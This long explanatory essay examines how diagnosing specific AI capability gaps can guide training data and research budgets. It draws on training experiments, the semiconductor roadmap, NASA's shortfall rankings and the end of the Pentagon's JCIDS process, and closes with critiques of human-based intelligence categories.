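A question's topic can be a poor guide to why a model answered it incorrectly. *Skill-Targeted Adaptive Training* (He, Panigrahi and colleagues, 2025) describes a small model that had to find an unknown constant in the equation of an ellipse. The model handled the geometry correctly but failed to solve the equation at the end. A method that looks for similar questions produced another question about ellipses, while the paper's own method produced a simple equation to solve.

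In this method, a reward model, which scores answers, identifies the questions that are difficult for a small "student" model. A stronger "teacher" model, GPT-4o mini, then reads the student's answers and lists the skills missing from each. The researchers use these lists either to select existing training questions or to have the teacher write new ones.

They compared this with choosing questions by their similarity to the difficult ones. Both approaches used 9,500 training examples based on about 4,000 different questions. The table shows average scores, in percent, on nine sets of mathematics problems.

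| Training data | Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct | Qwen2.5-3B |
|---|---|---|
| No further training | 30.5 | 39.4 |
| Selected by similarity | 32.8 | 41.6 |
| Selected by missing skill | 36.5 | 44.1 |
| Written by the teacher, guided by similarity | 33.0 | 41.6 |
| Written by the teacher, guided by missing skill | 37.2 | 44.6 |

Two of the nine sets have only 30 problems each. Without them, Llama's advantage from selecting data by skill rather than similarity falls from 3.7 points to 2.8. After a further round of reinforcement learning, the advantage across all nine sets was 1.9 points for Llama and 2.7 for Qwen. Other training may therefore provide some of the same benefit for Llama.

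Both families of models often failed at surprisingly basic skills, such as manipulating equations and expressions, even after extensive training on mathematics. Llama averaged 33.3% after training on the hardest problems, well below its average after training guided by the skill diagnosis.

In *Learn from Weaknesses*, Kim, Kim and Hwang (2026) tested how closely a diagnosis has to fit the model, using small agents that operate desktop software. A small agent and a larger one attempt the same tasks, and a language model writes a "weakness report" on the cases where only the larger one succeeds. Another model uses this report to write new training tasks.

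The small agent EvoCUA-8B averaged 40.7% on four applications before training. With an equal training budget, it averaged 55.2% when the task writer had the report and 45.7% when the task writer did not. In VSCode, a code editor, the agent reached 72.5% either way.

The researchers then trained agents on data based on another agent's weaknesses. This sometimes helped, but it could also lower scores. On spreadsheet tasks, OpenCUA-7B started at 11.9%. Data based on its own weaknesses raised this to 19.2%, but data based on EvoCUA's lowered it to 9.9%. Data based on OpenCUA's weaknesses, however, helped EvoCUA on spreadsheets almost as much as data based on EvoCUA's own.

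The training method mattered about as much as the diagnosis. Kim and colleagues distinguish planning errors, such as choosing the wrong kind of action, from execution errors, such as clicking in the wrong place, and correct only the part of the response that caused the failure. When they used the same targeted data but corrected the whole response, the average fell from 55.2% to 45.6%. Removing the weakness report lowered it by about the same amount.

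### A reasoning failure that wasn't one

Li, Yuan and Xu (2026), in *Data and Evaluation Closed-Loop for Model Capability Enhancement*, worked at a larger scale at the Chinese technology company Baidu. They consider a benchmark too broad a unit for deciding what data to collect, and a single question too unreliable. Between the two they put the "capability slice", a group of questions that are alike in four respects:

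| Dimension | What it describes | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Background condition | The information the model has to use | A whole passage |
| Task type | What the question asks for | An answer about the passage |
| Solving operation | The steps that lead to the answer | Combining several pieces of evidence |
| Output constraint | The form of the answer and how the test scores it | An exact match with the reference answer |

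To apply these labels to sixteen benchmarks, two language models labeled each question independently, and people decided the cases in which they disagreed.

In the first case, the team trained an existing model on another 200 billion tokens (words or pieces of words), and its scores rose on fifteen of the sixteen benchmarks. On the other, a set of difficult reasoning tasks called BBH, its score fell from 47.27 to 25.14. The extra training seemed to have damaged the model's reasoning.

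When Li and colleagues grouped the questions by output constraint, they found that accuracy had also more than halved on single-answer multiple-choice questions. They read some of the answers and found that the model often gave the right option but kept writing, so the scoring program rejected the answer for not matching the reference exactly.

On questions with a fixed set of answers, the model's response now began with the correct one 69.25% of the time, up from 50.39% before the extra training. But the scoring program accepted only 37.34% of these responses, so the measured accuracy was

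0.6925 × 0.3734 ≈ 25.9%

In about 60% of the responses with extra text, the addition began with the marker for a new web document. This led the team to a fault in the training code. The training documents ended with the proper end marker, but the code left it out when calculating the model's errors, so the model never learned to end its own text.

The team repeated the training with the same data and corrected only this fault. The BBH score rose to 66.44, well above its starting value. The share of responses that began with the correct answer hardly changed, but the scoring program now accepted 99.69% of them.

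The four dimensions helped by directing attention to the form of the answer, but they weren't enough to locate the fault. Accuracy had fallen for every kind of output constraint, and people had to read the answers and the code to find out why.

Zeng and colleagues found something similar with Chatbot Arena, where people vote on which of two models gave the better answer. GPT-4 ranked unexpectedly low on a branch about ethical and inclusive communication. Many requests in that branch were toxic, and voters tended to prefer models that complied over models that refused. The problem lay in the voting, so more training data on communication would not have fixed it.

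### Data for weak combinations

In the second case, Baidu's model did lack an ability, and it almost never solved a problem from the AIME mathematics competition. Li and colleagues sorted 9,304 questions from three easier mathematics benchmarks by the operations they required. The model correctly answered 74% of the questions that needed only arithmetic. Its accuracy fell to 27% on questions that combined arithmetic with four other operations, including setting up equations and transforming symbols.

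Each operation, pair and group of three received a weakness score, which rises with the error rate and with the extra difficulty of combining operations. Suppose adding a second operation to the first lowers accuracy by 20 percentage points, adding a different one lowers it by 30, and adding both lowers it by 60. The two pairs explain 50 of those points, and the other 10 count toward the score of the group of three. Combinations with few test questions count for less, because their error rates are less certain.

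The team then trained the model twice on 100 billion tokens. Each run included 10 billion tokens of mathematics exercises from the same pool of 15 billion. In one run they sampled the exercises without regard to the diagnosis, and in the other they favored exercises that required the weak combinations.

They reported the results mainly as Pass@128, the share of problems that a model solves at least once in 128 independent attempts. This measure is very generous. If a model has a probability p of solving a problem on each attempt, its chance of at least one success is

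1 − (1 − p)¹²⁸

which is already 47% when p is 0.5%. Each year's AIME set has 30 problems, so one problem is worth 3.33 percentage points.

| | Before | Untargeted data | Targeted data |
|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2025, Pass@128 | 6.67% (2 problems) | 6.67% (2) | 26.67% (8) |
| AIME 2026, Pass@128 | 0% (0 problems) | 6.67% (2) | 26.67% (8) |
| AIME 2025, single attempt | 0.05% | 0.05% | 0.73% |
| AIME 2026, single attempt | 0% | 0.08% | 0.47% |
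| MATH500, Pass@128 | 76.0% | 77.2% | 81.0% |
| GSM8K, standard test | 69.67% | 69.90% | 68.61% |

The last two columns give the fair comparison because both runs had the same amount of extra training. Targeting raised the number of AIME problems solved from 4 to 16 out of 60. This is a large difference for a change in which exercises the model saw, but it comes from one training run of each kind, and the difference might be larger or smaller in another pair. A user who asked the model an AIME problem once would still almost always get a wrong answer.

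The effect nearly disappeared on standard tests. Accuracy on the ten weakest groups of three operations rose by an average of 0.19 points on ordinary mathematics questions, compared with 4.47 points on MATH500 with 128 attempts. Accuracy on the standard tests fell slightly for questions that required keeping track of several conditions, although these were among the main targets. Li and colleagues suggest that the model can now find the right solution to such problems but doesn't yet favor it, which would fit both results. A laboratory could therefore judge the same training a success or a failure depending on how many attempts it allows the model.

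### When targeting made no difference

*Concentration, Not Uncertainty* (Dobhal and Singh, 2026) reports a negative result from 103 training runs of models that outline camouflaged animals in photographs. Dobhal and Singh sorted 4,040 real images into 75 clusters by visual similarity and measured how uncertain the model was about each cluster. They then added 1,000 synthetic images, most of them for the clusters where the model was least certain.

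Over eight runs of each, models trained on targeted data scored 0.0024 higher than models trained on random data, on a scale from 0 to 1. The difference had to exceed 0.0069 to stand out from the normal variation between runs. The researchers then targeted the data using the model's true errors on the test instead of its uncertainty, although no developer would know those errors in practice. The advantage over random data was only 0.0008. Their setup could detect an effect of about 0.02, so it would have revealed a large benefit but could have missed a small one.

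They also identified a weakness in the usual comparison between targeted and random data sets. The targeted set is also more concentrated, with many examples in a few categories. To separate the effects of targeting and concentration, Dobhal and Singh kept the same uneven shares but assigned them to the wrong clusters. This made no detectable difference to accuracy, even when they gave the largest shares to the clusters the model was most certain about.

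The Baidu experiment had no such control, so some of its gain could have come from concentrating on complicated exercises, whether or not they matched the model's weaknesses. The evidence from He and colleagues is stronger on this point because their two methods used about the same number of different questions. The evidence from Kim and colleagues is also stronger because they used the same procedure with another agent's weaknesses.

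*LoRA Enhanced Contrastive Learning with SAS Vision Transformers* (2026) reports a second negative result. It compared training an image-recognition model on its hardest cases with training it on random ones, and the hard cases gave no reliable benefit. This is probably because they came from data the model had already almost mastered, while the errors that mattered occurred in images from new places.

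A gap can also be too wide for the available data. *Learning from the Gap Between Pass@K and Pass@1* (2026) describes a method that selects problems a model gets wrong at first but solves within a set number of attempts, then trains the model on its own correct solutions. With equal budgets, this method did better than uniform selection on two logic benchmarks. Training on problems the model could not solve even with repeated attempts made it worse at problems it had already mastered, unless the training data included some familiar material. Accuracy also rose more when training used more problems with fewer repeats, by 2.94 points with 188 problems used four times each and by 2.33 points with 94 problems used eight times each.

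### What the useful categories had in common

The categories that worked were much narrower than "reasoning" or "mathematics". "Solving equations" is specific enough for a teacher model to write suitable exercises, and the exercises are easy to check. Each category also came with a remedy, usually matching data and a way to train on it. In the first Baidu case, the remedy was a code change, and no category of data would have led to it.

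The successful diagnoses also relied on the model's own failures. But Dobhal and Singh's experiment with the true errors showed that knowing where a model fails isn't enough. Their clusters grouped images that looked alike, but the model may have failed on them for different reasons. Choosing mathematics questions by similarity has the same drawback, which is probably why it helped so little with the ellipse. A category is more useful when its members share a cause of failure, because one remedy can then fix many of them.

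None of these experiments compared its categories with the ten abilities of Hendrycks and colleagues or the ten faculties of Burnell and colleagues. The experiments are good evidence that a detailed diagnosis can improve on a general description, but they don't show how much a laboratory would lose by starting from a psychological scheme and then subdividing it.

### From training data to research programs

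In most of the successful experiments, somebody already knew how to do what the model couldn't. The experiments by He and colleagues and by Kim and colleagues used a stronger model as a teacher, and Baidu had billions of tokens of suitable exercises. A research program often starts without either. For example, selecting better data on lasting memory doesn't help if there is no method yet for learning from it. Kim and colleagues say that their approach may not help an agent that lacks basic skills in operating a computer. Li and colleagues similarly say that exercises can't create an ability that the model had no chance to learn from the underlying material.

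The experiments also had a quick and clear measure of success. The researchers usually diagnosed a model on one part of a benchmark and tested it on another part or on related tests. A funder who supports work on memory or social skills wants benefits in settings that no current benchmark covers, and may wait years to see them. The funder also can't rerun a five-year research program with different priorities, whereas Zeng and colleagues could repeat each training run five times.

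A long research program will also outlast the model whose weaknesses prompted it. Training data aimed at EvoCUA's weaknesses harmed OpenCUA, which shows that a diagnosis can be wrong even for a similar model of the same generation. But He and colleagues found that models from different families shared most of their missing skills. A program aimed at a weakness that many models share, and that has persisted through several generations, is therefore a safer choice than one based on the weaknesses of the latest model.

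Experiments with a single model can't show whether it would be better to wait for a stronger model before training a missing skill. Marosi and Antal (2026), in *General progress substitutes for specific training data in language models*, withheld the training signal for particular skills, such as responding to check in chess, and supplied it later. The models had already learned part of the skill from the rest of their training and needed only a small fraction of the data that a new model would have needed. That fraction shrank as the models improved. For gaps of this kind, a funder could save money by waiting for a better general model and then adding the missing skill. The delay is itself a drawback, however, and the saving depends on the rest of the training supplying most of what the skill requires, which nobody has shown for an ability such as lasting memory.

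## What lists of gaps have done to research budgets

The best evidence on how gap lists affect large budgets comes from the semiconductor industry, NASA and the US military, which each kept a formal list of missing capabilities for years. The chip industry's list redirected research and probably helped speed up progress. NASA's list was much less closely tied to what the agency funded, and in 2025 the Pentagon decided to abolish the military's process. In AI, very few spending decisions have a documented link to a list of gaps, and the sums are small.

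### The semiconductor roadmap

In 1987, an advisory board to the US Defense Department warned that American chip makers were rapidly losing ground. The government responded by paying half the cost of SEMATECH, a research consortium of US chip companies with a budget of $200 million a year. In November 1992, SEMATECH and other organizations brought about 200 people from industry, universities and government to a workshop in Texas, where they worked out what each of the next five generations of chips would require. Their work became a 15-year national roadmap, which turned international in 1998 when industry associations from Europe, Japan, Korea and Taiwan joined.

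The core of the roadmap was a set of tables. Each row gave a technical requirement, such as the width of the finest lines on a chip, and each column gave a year. The number in a cell was the value that chip makers would have to reach in that year to keep up the industry's usual rate of improvement. In the *International Technology Roadmap for Semiconductors* (2011), or ITRS, the editors marked the cells in four ways:

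- manufacturers have a solution and are optimizing it;
- manufacturers know a solution, but it needs more development;
- manufacturers know an interim solution, which is good enough to start production on time;
- nobody knows a solution that would work in mass production.

Cells of the last kind were red, and people in the industry called them the "Red Brick Wall".

These marks resemble the three classes of advance that Khoja and Hiscott used for AI, but each one applies to a specific number in a specific year. A line width could have a known solution for next year's value and none for the value five years later. The editors also updated the tables every year, so a wrong mark could soon be corrected. But a funder couldn't tell from the color alone why a cell was red. According to ITRS, red could mean that the industry expected to reach the value by some unknown route, or that it expected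 never to reach the value, for example because another approach would make it irrelevant. Research money can turn the first kind of cell yellow but is largely wasted on the second.

The clearest effect on a budget came from the roadmap's 1992 edition. Spencer and Seidel, in *International Technology Roadmaps*, report that its contributors found the industry's investments out of balance between manufacturing technology on one side and design, testing, packaging and design software on the other. In 1993, SEMATECH's board ordered new work in the neglected areas. Spencer ran SEMATECH and Seidel worked there, so both had an interest in presenting the roadmap as a success. But they describe a specific decision that followed from comparing categories, which most accounts of gap lists do not.

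The roadmap also steered university research. By 1995, engineers could see that if the insulating layer inside a transistor kept shrinking at the same rate, it would be 0.3 nanometers thick by 2005, a single layer of the material. According to the first international roadmap, the industry would have to replace every part of the traditional transistor except the silicon wafer underneath. *Lessons from Building a Global Technological Roadmap at the Innovation Frontier*, the abstract of a 2014 conference talk, traces the Focus Center Research Program, a group of university research clusters, to these problems.

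In the early 1990s, a new generation of chip manufacturing technology arrived about every three years, and SEMATECH set out to shorten the interval to two. *Economic Impacts of International R&D Coordination* (Flamm, 2009) describes how companies used the roadmap to identify likely "showstoppers", technologies that could delay the whole schedule, and intensified research on them. The industry moved to a two-year cycle in 1995. Quality-adjusted microprocessor prices fell by 40% a year from 1991 to 1995 and by 62% a year over the next four years.

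Flamm attributes about half of the late-1990s decline to cheaper manufacturing, and between a sixth and a third of that half to the faster schedule. The schedule's share of the total was therefore between

0.5 × 1/6 ≈ 8% and 0.5 × 1/3 ≈ 17%

This leaves out some benefits, such as the higher speed of smaller transistors, but it measures the effect of the faster schedule, which had other causes besides the roadmap. Global competition was intensifying, and the industry soon beat the three years between generations that the 1994 national roadmap still assumed. SEMATECH had chosen the faster pace as a strategy, and the list helped hundreds of companies coordinate their work around it. Flamm was also not a neutral observer, because he had helped devise the Defense Department policy that encouraged SEMATECH to admit foreign companies.

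Competitors had good reasons to share this information. A chip maker can't produce a new generation of chips until other companies have developed the materials and machines it requires. *Driving Semiconductor Innovation* (2020), a history of Moore's law at Fairchild and Intel, argues that Gordon Moore and his closest associates established the roadmaps to set the direction and pace of that work. A US law from the 1980s also gave registered research consortia limited protection from antitrust suits.

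An ITRS edition from the early 2000s placed most of its red cells within five years, but Flamm found that new generations kept arriving on the two-year schedule for years afterward. *Looking to the Future* (2016) reports that the 2016 edition was the last, and that a broader roadmap for devices and systems would replace it because the uses of semiconductors had changed. Earlier forecasts had underestimated how quickly line widths would shrink, and had missed the move of memory controllers and other components onto the main processor. The original categories followed the steps of making a chip, so they became less useful once much of the progress came from how engineers combined components.

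### NASA's ranked shortfalls

In April 2024, NASA published a list of 187 technology needs in 20 categories, such as power, propulsion and dust mitigation, and asked the aerospace community to score the importance of each need from 0 to 9. NASA calls these needs "shortfalls" rather than "gaps". NASA's *Civil Space Shortfalls* (2026) explains that a gap implies people know both the current technology and the technology they need, while with a shortfall they may know only the current technology. Lasting memory in AI would be a shortfall by this definition, since nobody yet knows which technology would provide it.

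NASA's *Civil Space Shortfall Ranking* (2024) combines 1,231 responses, 769 of them from inside the agency. NASA sorted the responses into nine groups, averaged the scores within each group, and combined the averages using preset weights. Its own groups received two thirds of the total weight. Two of them, the directorate that prepares human exploration and the one that runs science missions, had widely different priorities.

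| Shortfall | Exploration rank | Science rank | Overall rank |
|---|---|---|---|
| Surviving the lunar night | 4 | 9 | 1 |
| High-performance computing on spacecraft | 34 | 1 | 3 |
| Nuclear electric propulsion for human missions | 7 | Not ranked | 8 |
| Propulsion for small spacecraft | Not ranked | 3 | 41 |
| Passive protection from dust | 1 | 72 | 47 |
| Adaptable intelligence and online learning for robots | 125 | 61 | 177 |

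Dust is a serious problem for people and machines that must work on the Moon for months, but not for a space telescope, so its overall rank of 47th describes neither group's needs. Such an average is useful where the groups agree, as they did on the lunar night, which every group ranked in its top ten. NASA found broad support for the top 30 items but mixed priorities beyond the top quarter of the list, where each group probably favored its own interests. Learning from experience, which Hendrycks and colleagues treat as a central gap in AI, came 177th out of 187 among people whose goal was to explore space.

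The scoring method also made it hard to set priorities. The exploration directorate gave the maximum score of 9 to 40 different shortfalls, since there was no limit on how many high scores it could give. In the middle of the overall list, only 0.23 points separated 47th place from 63rd. For its second ranking in 2026, NASA merged the 187 items into 32 and, according to New Space Economy (2026), asked outside respondents to rank just their top 15. Respondents now have to choose, but each of the 32 items covers several technologies with different costs and levels of maturity.

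NASA (2026) says that it used the new ranking, along with other agency initiatives, scientific needs and possible partnerships, to select 40 focus areas for its investments in fiscal year 2026. The full list in SpaceQ's *NASA aligns space technology investments with industry shortfalls and Ignition initiative* (2026) shows how much these other considerations mattered. It includes instruments for diagnosing electric propulsion in space, which ranked 173rd in 2024, but not fire safety in habitats, which ranked 10th. Another part of NASA may be paying for fire safety, and the agency always described the ranking as one factor among several. But someone who knew only the 2024 ranking could not have predicted the focus areas with much confidence.

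Many of the focus areas concern work on the lunar surface, which was also the top priority in both rankings. This agreement is weak evidence that the rankings changed anything, because NASA was already planning to return to the Moon. Congress also limits how much any list can change spending. NASA's inspector general found that Congress had assigned $337 million, almost a third of the space technology directorate's budget, to projects related to the Moon and Mars plans. In an earlier audit, the inspector general had concluded that NASA needed more consistent ways to track the return on its technology investments. Without them, NASA could not easily tell whether a ranking had led to better spending, even if the budget had followed it exactly.

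### Why the Pentagon gave up its gap process

For 22 years, the US military identified missing capabilities through the Joint Capabilities Integration and Development System (JCIDS). An army or navy team that wanted a new system wrote a document describing the capability gap, and a council of senior officers from all the services then decided whether the need was valid. This was supposed to prevent each service from buying equipment without regard to the others.

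On August 20, 2025, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth and Deputy Secretary Steve Feinberg ordered the military to close JCIDS within 120 days and returned responsibility for requirements to the individual services (*Hegseth Cuts JCIDS in Move to Speed Weapons Development*, Air & Space Forces Magazine). According to an opinion article in Breaking Defense (2025), the process once took 800 days to approve a single document, and often nothing happened afterward. The article supports the decision, so the 800 days may be an extreme case.

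An 800-day delay would be far worse in AI. If METR's time horizon doubles every seven months, it grows more than 13-fold over that period. By the time a committee had approved a document about AI's difficulty with day-long tasks, models would be completing tasks that take people about two weeks.

The same Pentagon council will now rank "key operational problems" every year, and MeriTalk's *Pentagon Ends JCIDS in Major Requirements Reform* describes a new board that will connect these priorities with money. The Pentagon's order, *Reforming the Joint Requirements Process to Accelerate Fielding of Warfighting Capabilities*, calls for closer links between setting requirements and assigning resources, so that budgets go to the most critical needs. Under JCIDS, the military could document a gap in great detail without anyone having to pay to close it. The Pentagon treats this as a fault of the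 process, but the reform is too recent to show whether the new board will do better.

### Prize money for missing tests

The clearest public case of a classified list of gaps guiding an AI laboratory's spending is a contest that Google DeepMind ran in 2026 with Kaggle, Google's platform for data science competitions. Entrants had from March 17 to April 16 to design tests and try them on leading models. The tests had to address one of the five faculties that Burnell and colleagues had judged most in need of tests.

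The prizes totaled $200,000. The two best entries for each faculty would receive $10,000 each, and the four best entries overall would receive another $25,000 each. The scheme therefore determined which faculties would get money but didn't rank them, since each had $20,000 reserved for it whether its tests were nearly adequate or almost nonexistent.

*Kaggle AGI Progress 2026* (2026), a contestant's account, describes the competition's premise that existing benchmarks mix recall with reasoning, so a high score may reflect either. The contestant hadn't entered a Kaggle competition for some time and chose executive functions from the list. This is a small example of the list attracting someone who might otherwise have worked on something else.

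Google planned to announce the results on June 1. Even excellent winning entries would show only that prize money can buy tests. To affect a research budget, a test must reveal a weakness that a laboratory then decides to fix, and no AI laboratory has publicly described that whole sequence for any of the five faculties. Public funders have documented little more. Mineault and colleagues proposed that public money should pay for data on missing abilities, but their proposal does not show that any funder has done so. The best evidence that a diagnosis improves the use of resources in AI still comes from training experiments such as Baidu's.

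The ARC Prize shows that publicity and money can draw researchers to a single gap. In 2024 it offered $1 million for progress on the visual puzzles of ARC-AGI-1. ARC Prize (2024) reports that 1,430 teams took part and that the best score rose from 33% to 55.5%. At least seven well-funded startups changed their priorities to work on the puzzles, and several large companies told the organizers that they had begun internal projects. The 2025 contest used the harder ARC-AGI-2. ARC Prize (2025) counted 1,455 teams, and paper submissions rose from 47 to 90.

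The ARC Prize organizers report that seven startups changed direction, but they don't name the companies, and they benefit from showing that their contest matters. Still, this is a larger documented shift in effort than any list of AI gaps has produced. The ARC Prize offered a large prize for progress on one well-defined gap, scored automatically. It didn't use a set of categories, so its success doesn't show that sorting gaps is useful. It suggests that a funder who already knows which gap matters can attract people to it quite cheaply.

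### What the chip industry had and AI lacks

Four conditions helped the semiconductor roadmap to guide spending. The table compares them with NASA's ranking and with AI in late 2026.

| Condition | Semiconductors | NASA | AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| A shared target | Finer lines and cheaper chips by a set date | Moon, Mars and science missions, with competing needs | Several definitions of AGI |
| An agreed measure | Physical dimensions and production costs | Ratings of importance | Good for mathematics and much of coding, poor for judgment and lasting memory |
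| Known costs | Detailed for production, uncertain for research on red cells | Not part of the ranking | Roughly known for some training data, unknown for new methods |
| Willingness to disclose | Strong, because companies relied on the same suppliers | Strong, because NASA is a public agency | Weak among competing laboratories |

The biggest obstacle to a roadmap for AI research is the lack of a shared target. Chip companies disagreed about how to make finer lines, but they largely agreed that they needed them. In AI, a developer of office software, a roboticist and a safety institute can't agree on which gaps belong on the list. A group that does agree, such as the staff of one laboratory or the companies in one industry, could still build a useful roadmap for itself.

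AI most resembles the chip industry in how progress can be measured, but only for tasks whose results a computer can check. A roadmap for software engineering could set a required success rate for each task length and year, and mark which rates current methods are likely to reach. A roadmap for taste or scientific judgment would have to rely on ratings, as NASA's did, and those ratings would probably be just as generous.

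The 1992 roadmap also set a target for the cost of processing each square centimeter of silicon and divided it among the manufacturing steps, with 35% for lithography (printing the pattern on the chip) and 25% for the metal wiring and etching. These were the costs of making chips, not of inventing new methods, so even the chip industry could not estimate the cost of turning a red cell yellow. Similarly, AI developers can estimate the cost of more training data, but not the cost of finding a new way to store memories.

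AI companies mostly lack incentives to disclose their weaknesses. Intel needed its suppliers to know what it would require in five years, but an AI company can develop its own training methods, and disclosing a weakness may help a rival more than a supplier. These incentives may change where companies buy from the same outside firms, such as suppliers of chips or specialized training data. Companies would agree more easily on a shared list of data needs than on a shared list of weaknesses, because each could state what it wanted to buy without revealing how badly its model performed.

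### When a public list speeds up what it describes

Publishing a gap can encourage people to close it, which is a drawback if closing it would make AI more dangerous. Some people want to slow progress in long-term planning, learning that persists and the automation of AI research, because these abilities would let AI act with less human help. A public list shows every developer where such abilities are still weak. If the list comes with a test, developers also have a score to improve.

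The chip industry shows how a published schedule can become hard to escape. The ITRS editors accepted that the roadmap was to some extent a "self-fulfilling prophecy", because companies compared one another with its targets. As the cost of new factories rose, people in the industry repeatedly called for a return to a slower cycle. Flamm explains that these calls failed because a company gains nothing by slowing down if its rivals do the same, and may lose heavily if they don't. Later editions of the roadmap kept predicting that the cycle would slow, but the industry kept to the faster one. An AI roadmap with target dates could create the same pressure, even among companies that would all prefer more time.

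One reply is that the leading laboratories already know the gaps in their models. They can study how the models fail in private tests and in daily use, so they often know more than outsiders. When Khoja and Hiscott named continual learning as the main remaining obstacle, the largest companies were already investing heavily in it, so they can't have learned much from that conclusion.

The ARC Prize is evidence against a strong version of this reply. The large companies that began internal projects must have already known that their models did badly on such puzzles, since the benchmark was public. The prize probably changed how much attention and prestige a good score brought. A list can therefore redirect effort without giving anyone new information. Lists may have a larger effect on startups and academic groups, which have fewer ways to find out what the best models lack.

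Publishing a large set of failed tasks with correct answers helps developers more than stating that models lack lasting memory, because the tasks are close to being training data and the statement adds little to what developers know. A safety institute could publish scores by category and keep the tasks private, as Burnell and colleagues recommend. Forecasters and governments could still follow the dangerous abilities, although the incentive to compete for the top score would remain.

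The effect on safety also differs between gaps. Better metacognition would help a model recognize when it is likely to be wrong, which most people concerned about safety would welcome, although it would also make the model more capable. Progress in long-term planning has a less obvious benefit for safety. DeepMind's contest offered the same prizes for metacognition as for executive functions, a category that includes planning.

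## Assumptions about intelligence built into the categories

Google DeepMind offered prizes for tests of metacognition and executive functions, which are psychologists' names for human abilities. An engineer who had never studied people might have sorted the same AI failures differently. The choice of categories depends on assumptions about what intelligence is, and these assumptions affect budgets because a funder can only pay to close gaps that the categories include.

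### People as the model

Hendrycks and colleagues justify their list of human abilities on the grounds that people are the only existing example of general intelligence. This is a good reason to think that these abilities are sufficient, since they are enough for people, and no other set is known to be. It doesn't show that a machine needs all of them, or that it needs nothing else.

Goldfeder, Wyder, Yann LeCun and colleagues (2026), in *AI Must Embrace Specialization via Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence*, deny that human intelligence is general. They argue that evolution fitted people to the tasks that mattered for survival, and that people feel general because they can't perceive their own blind spots. Magnus Carlsen, perhaps the best human chess player ever, is good at chess only by human standards, since it isn't hard to write a program that plays far better.

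Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, has objected that this argument confuses general intelligence with universal intelligence. A universal intelligence would act well in every environment a computer could simulate. Hassabis considers the brain general in a weaker sense, because it could learn anything computable given enough time, memory and data. Goldfeder and colleagues reply that real people have limited time, memory and attention, so they can handle only a tiny fraction of all possible problems.

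Both claims can be true, since one concerns a brain with unlimited resources and the other a brain with real ones. Most of those possible problems are useless to everyone, and Goldfeder and colleagues limit their goal to useful tasks. Their argument matters more for its implication that a scheme based on human abilities can miss some categories. Such a scheme has no category for predicting a protein's shape from its chemical sequence, which nobody can do unaided, although AI has made dramatic progress on it.

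A list of human abilities may also include some that a machine doesn't need in the same form, such as holding a telephone number in mind. Hou and colleagues' negative result for psychological groups of tasks is consistent with this concern, though it doesn't identify a better list. Human categories are easiest to defend when the goal is to do human work, because people designed that work around their own strengths and limits.

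### How settled the human list is

Hendrycks and colleagues call CHC theory the most empirically validated model of human intelligence, but they also refer readers to scholarly discussion of its limits, including a 2019 critique by the psychologists Gary Canivez and Eric Youngstrom. Critics say the theory describes which test scores rise and fall together but explains little about why, and makes few predictions that could turn out to be wrong. They also say that independent researchers have not consistently found the same factors, and that there is little evidence the theory helps psychologists identify pupils with learning disorders or choose how to help them. Similarly, an accurate profile of an AI model may not show what would improve it.

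Some critics also call the evidence circular, because the developers of the Woodcock–Johnson intelligence tests used the theory to design the tests, then used the results to support the theory. McGrew (2023), in *Carroll’s Three-Stratum (3S) Cognitive Ability Theory at 30 Years*, accepts this criticism of the early research but considers it "now moot", because the theory now belongs to a much wider community of researchers. McGrew cites a study of more than 3,900 people and six sets of intelligence tests that supported the theory's classification of 65 of 66 tests.

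This is good evidence that the tests group together as the theory predicts, but weaker evidence that the groups are natural divisions of the mind, because most major intelligence tests now follow CHC theory and their designers probably chose many tasks to fit it. McGrew also has a stake in the question because he co-wrote both the Woodcock–Johnson tests and *A Definition of AGI*.

The Cattell-Horn-Carroll (CHC) theory is less unified than its name suggests, according to McGrew's history of it. In 1999, Richard Woodcock persuaded John Horn and John Carroll to accept a joint label, mainly to make communication easier while two sets of tests were in development. Horn and Carroll never agreed about the general factor. Horn regarded it as a statistical by-product that corresponds to no real ability in the brain. Carroll thought it might have a biological basis but admitted that it could be a "mathematical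 artifact". Raymond Cattell preferred the idea of several general capacities, such as memory and speed. McGrew now recommends speaking of a family of CHC theories.

The disagreement between Carroll and Horn matters for scoring AI because Reynolds would give more weight to categories that correlate strongly with the general factor in people. If Carroll was right, those correlations may show which abilities are central, at least in people, but if Horn was right, they are a poor guide to what a laboratory should improve.

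Psychologists are still revising the list of abilities too. McGrew describes proposals to add emotional intelligence as a broad ability and to divide long-term memory in two. *A Definition of AGI* already divides memory in a similar way but has no category for emotional intelligence, and it spreads social skills across several categories. If it added an emotional intelligence category, a funder could see a low score there and pay for work to raise it.

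*A Psychometric Network Analysis of CHC Intelligence Measures* (McGrew, Schneider and colleagues, 2023) names two alternatives to theories built around a general factor. In process overlap theory, scores correlate because different tests draw on some of the same mental processes. In dynamic mutualism, they correlate because abilities help one another develop, as when a larger vocabulary makes it easier to learn from books. If something like mutualism holds for AI, closing one gap would partly close others, and scoring each gap separately would underestimate the benefit of closing it.

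### Abilities as separate parts

Reynolds describes intelligence as a "homeostatic property cluster", a term that philosophers of science apply to biological species. Members of a species share many features, and mechanisms such as reproduction and common ancestry keep those features together, although individuals vary and the boundaries are fuzzy. On this account, general intelligence consists of a set of abilities and the mechanisms that keep them working together under strain. For example, a person whose working memory is weakened by stress may compensate by concentrating harder or relying on existing knowledge.

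A single round of tests can't reveal these mechanisms. Reynolds would therefore repeat the tests after delays, with reworded questions, and with tools removed, and calculate three indices from 0 to 1:

- profile stability, which shows whether a system keeps the same pattern of strengths and weaknesses;
- durable learning, the share of newly taught material that the system retains after one, three and seven days;
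- error decay, which shows how far mistakes decrease over several attempts with feedback.

A system that lost half its score in every category would still have perfect profile stability, so Reynolds reports the change in level separately. The overall index is the geometric mean of the three. A system with 0.9 for profile stability, 0.9 for error decay and 0.2 for durable learning would get

(0.9 × 0.9 × 0.2)^(1/3) ≈ 0.55

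compared with an ordinary average of 0.67. All of these numbers are illustrative.

The cluster account, unlike a simple checklist, predicts what happens when one ability improves. Reynolds expects better durable learning to improve planning and tool use more than speed or answers to single factual questions. If all of them improved equally, or planning didn't improve at all, Reynolds would accept that the account was wrong about how these abilities depend on one another. A laboratory could run this test to help decide how much to spend on memory.

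Another prediction already looks doubtful. Reynolds expects models that retain little to get worse at new reasoning problems after three days without access to earlier sessions. But a model with frozen weights doesn't change in three days, so it should do as well on new problems in a fresh session as before. The cluster account may fit people, whose skills fade and need practice, better than today's models.

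Rich Sutton's "bitter lesson" is a more basic challenge to building AI from human categories. As Goldfeder and colleagues summarize his 2019 argument, methods that improve with more computing power tend to beat methods that rely on human knowledge of a field. A laboratory that designed a separate module for each of the ten faculties would be betting against this pattern.

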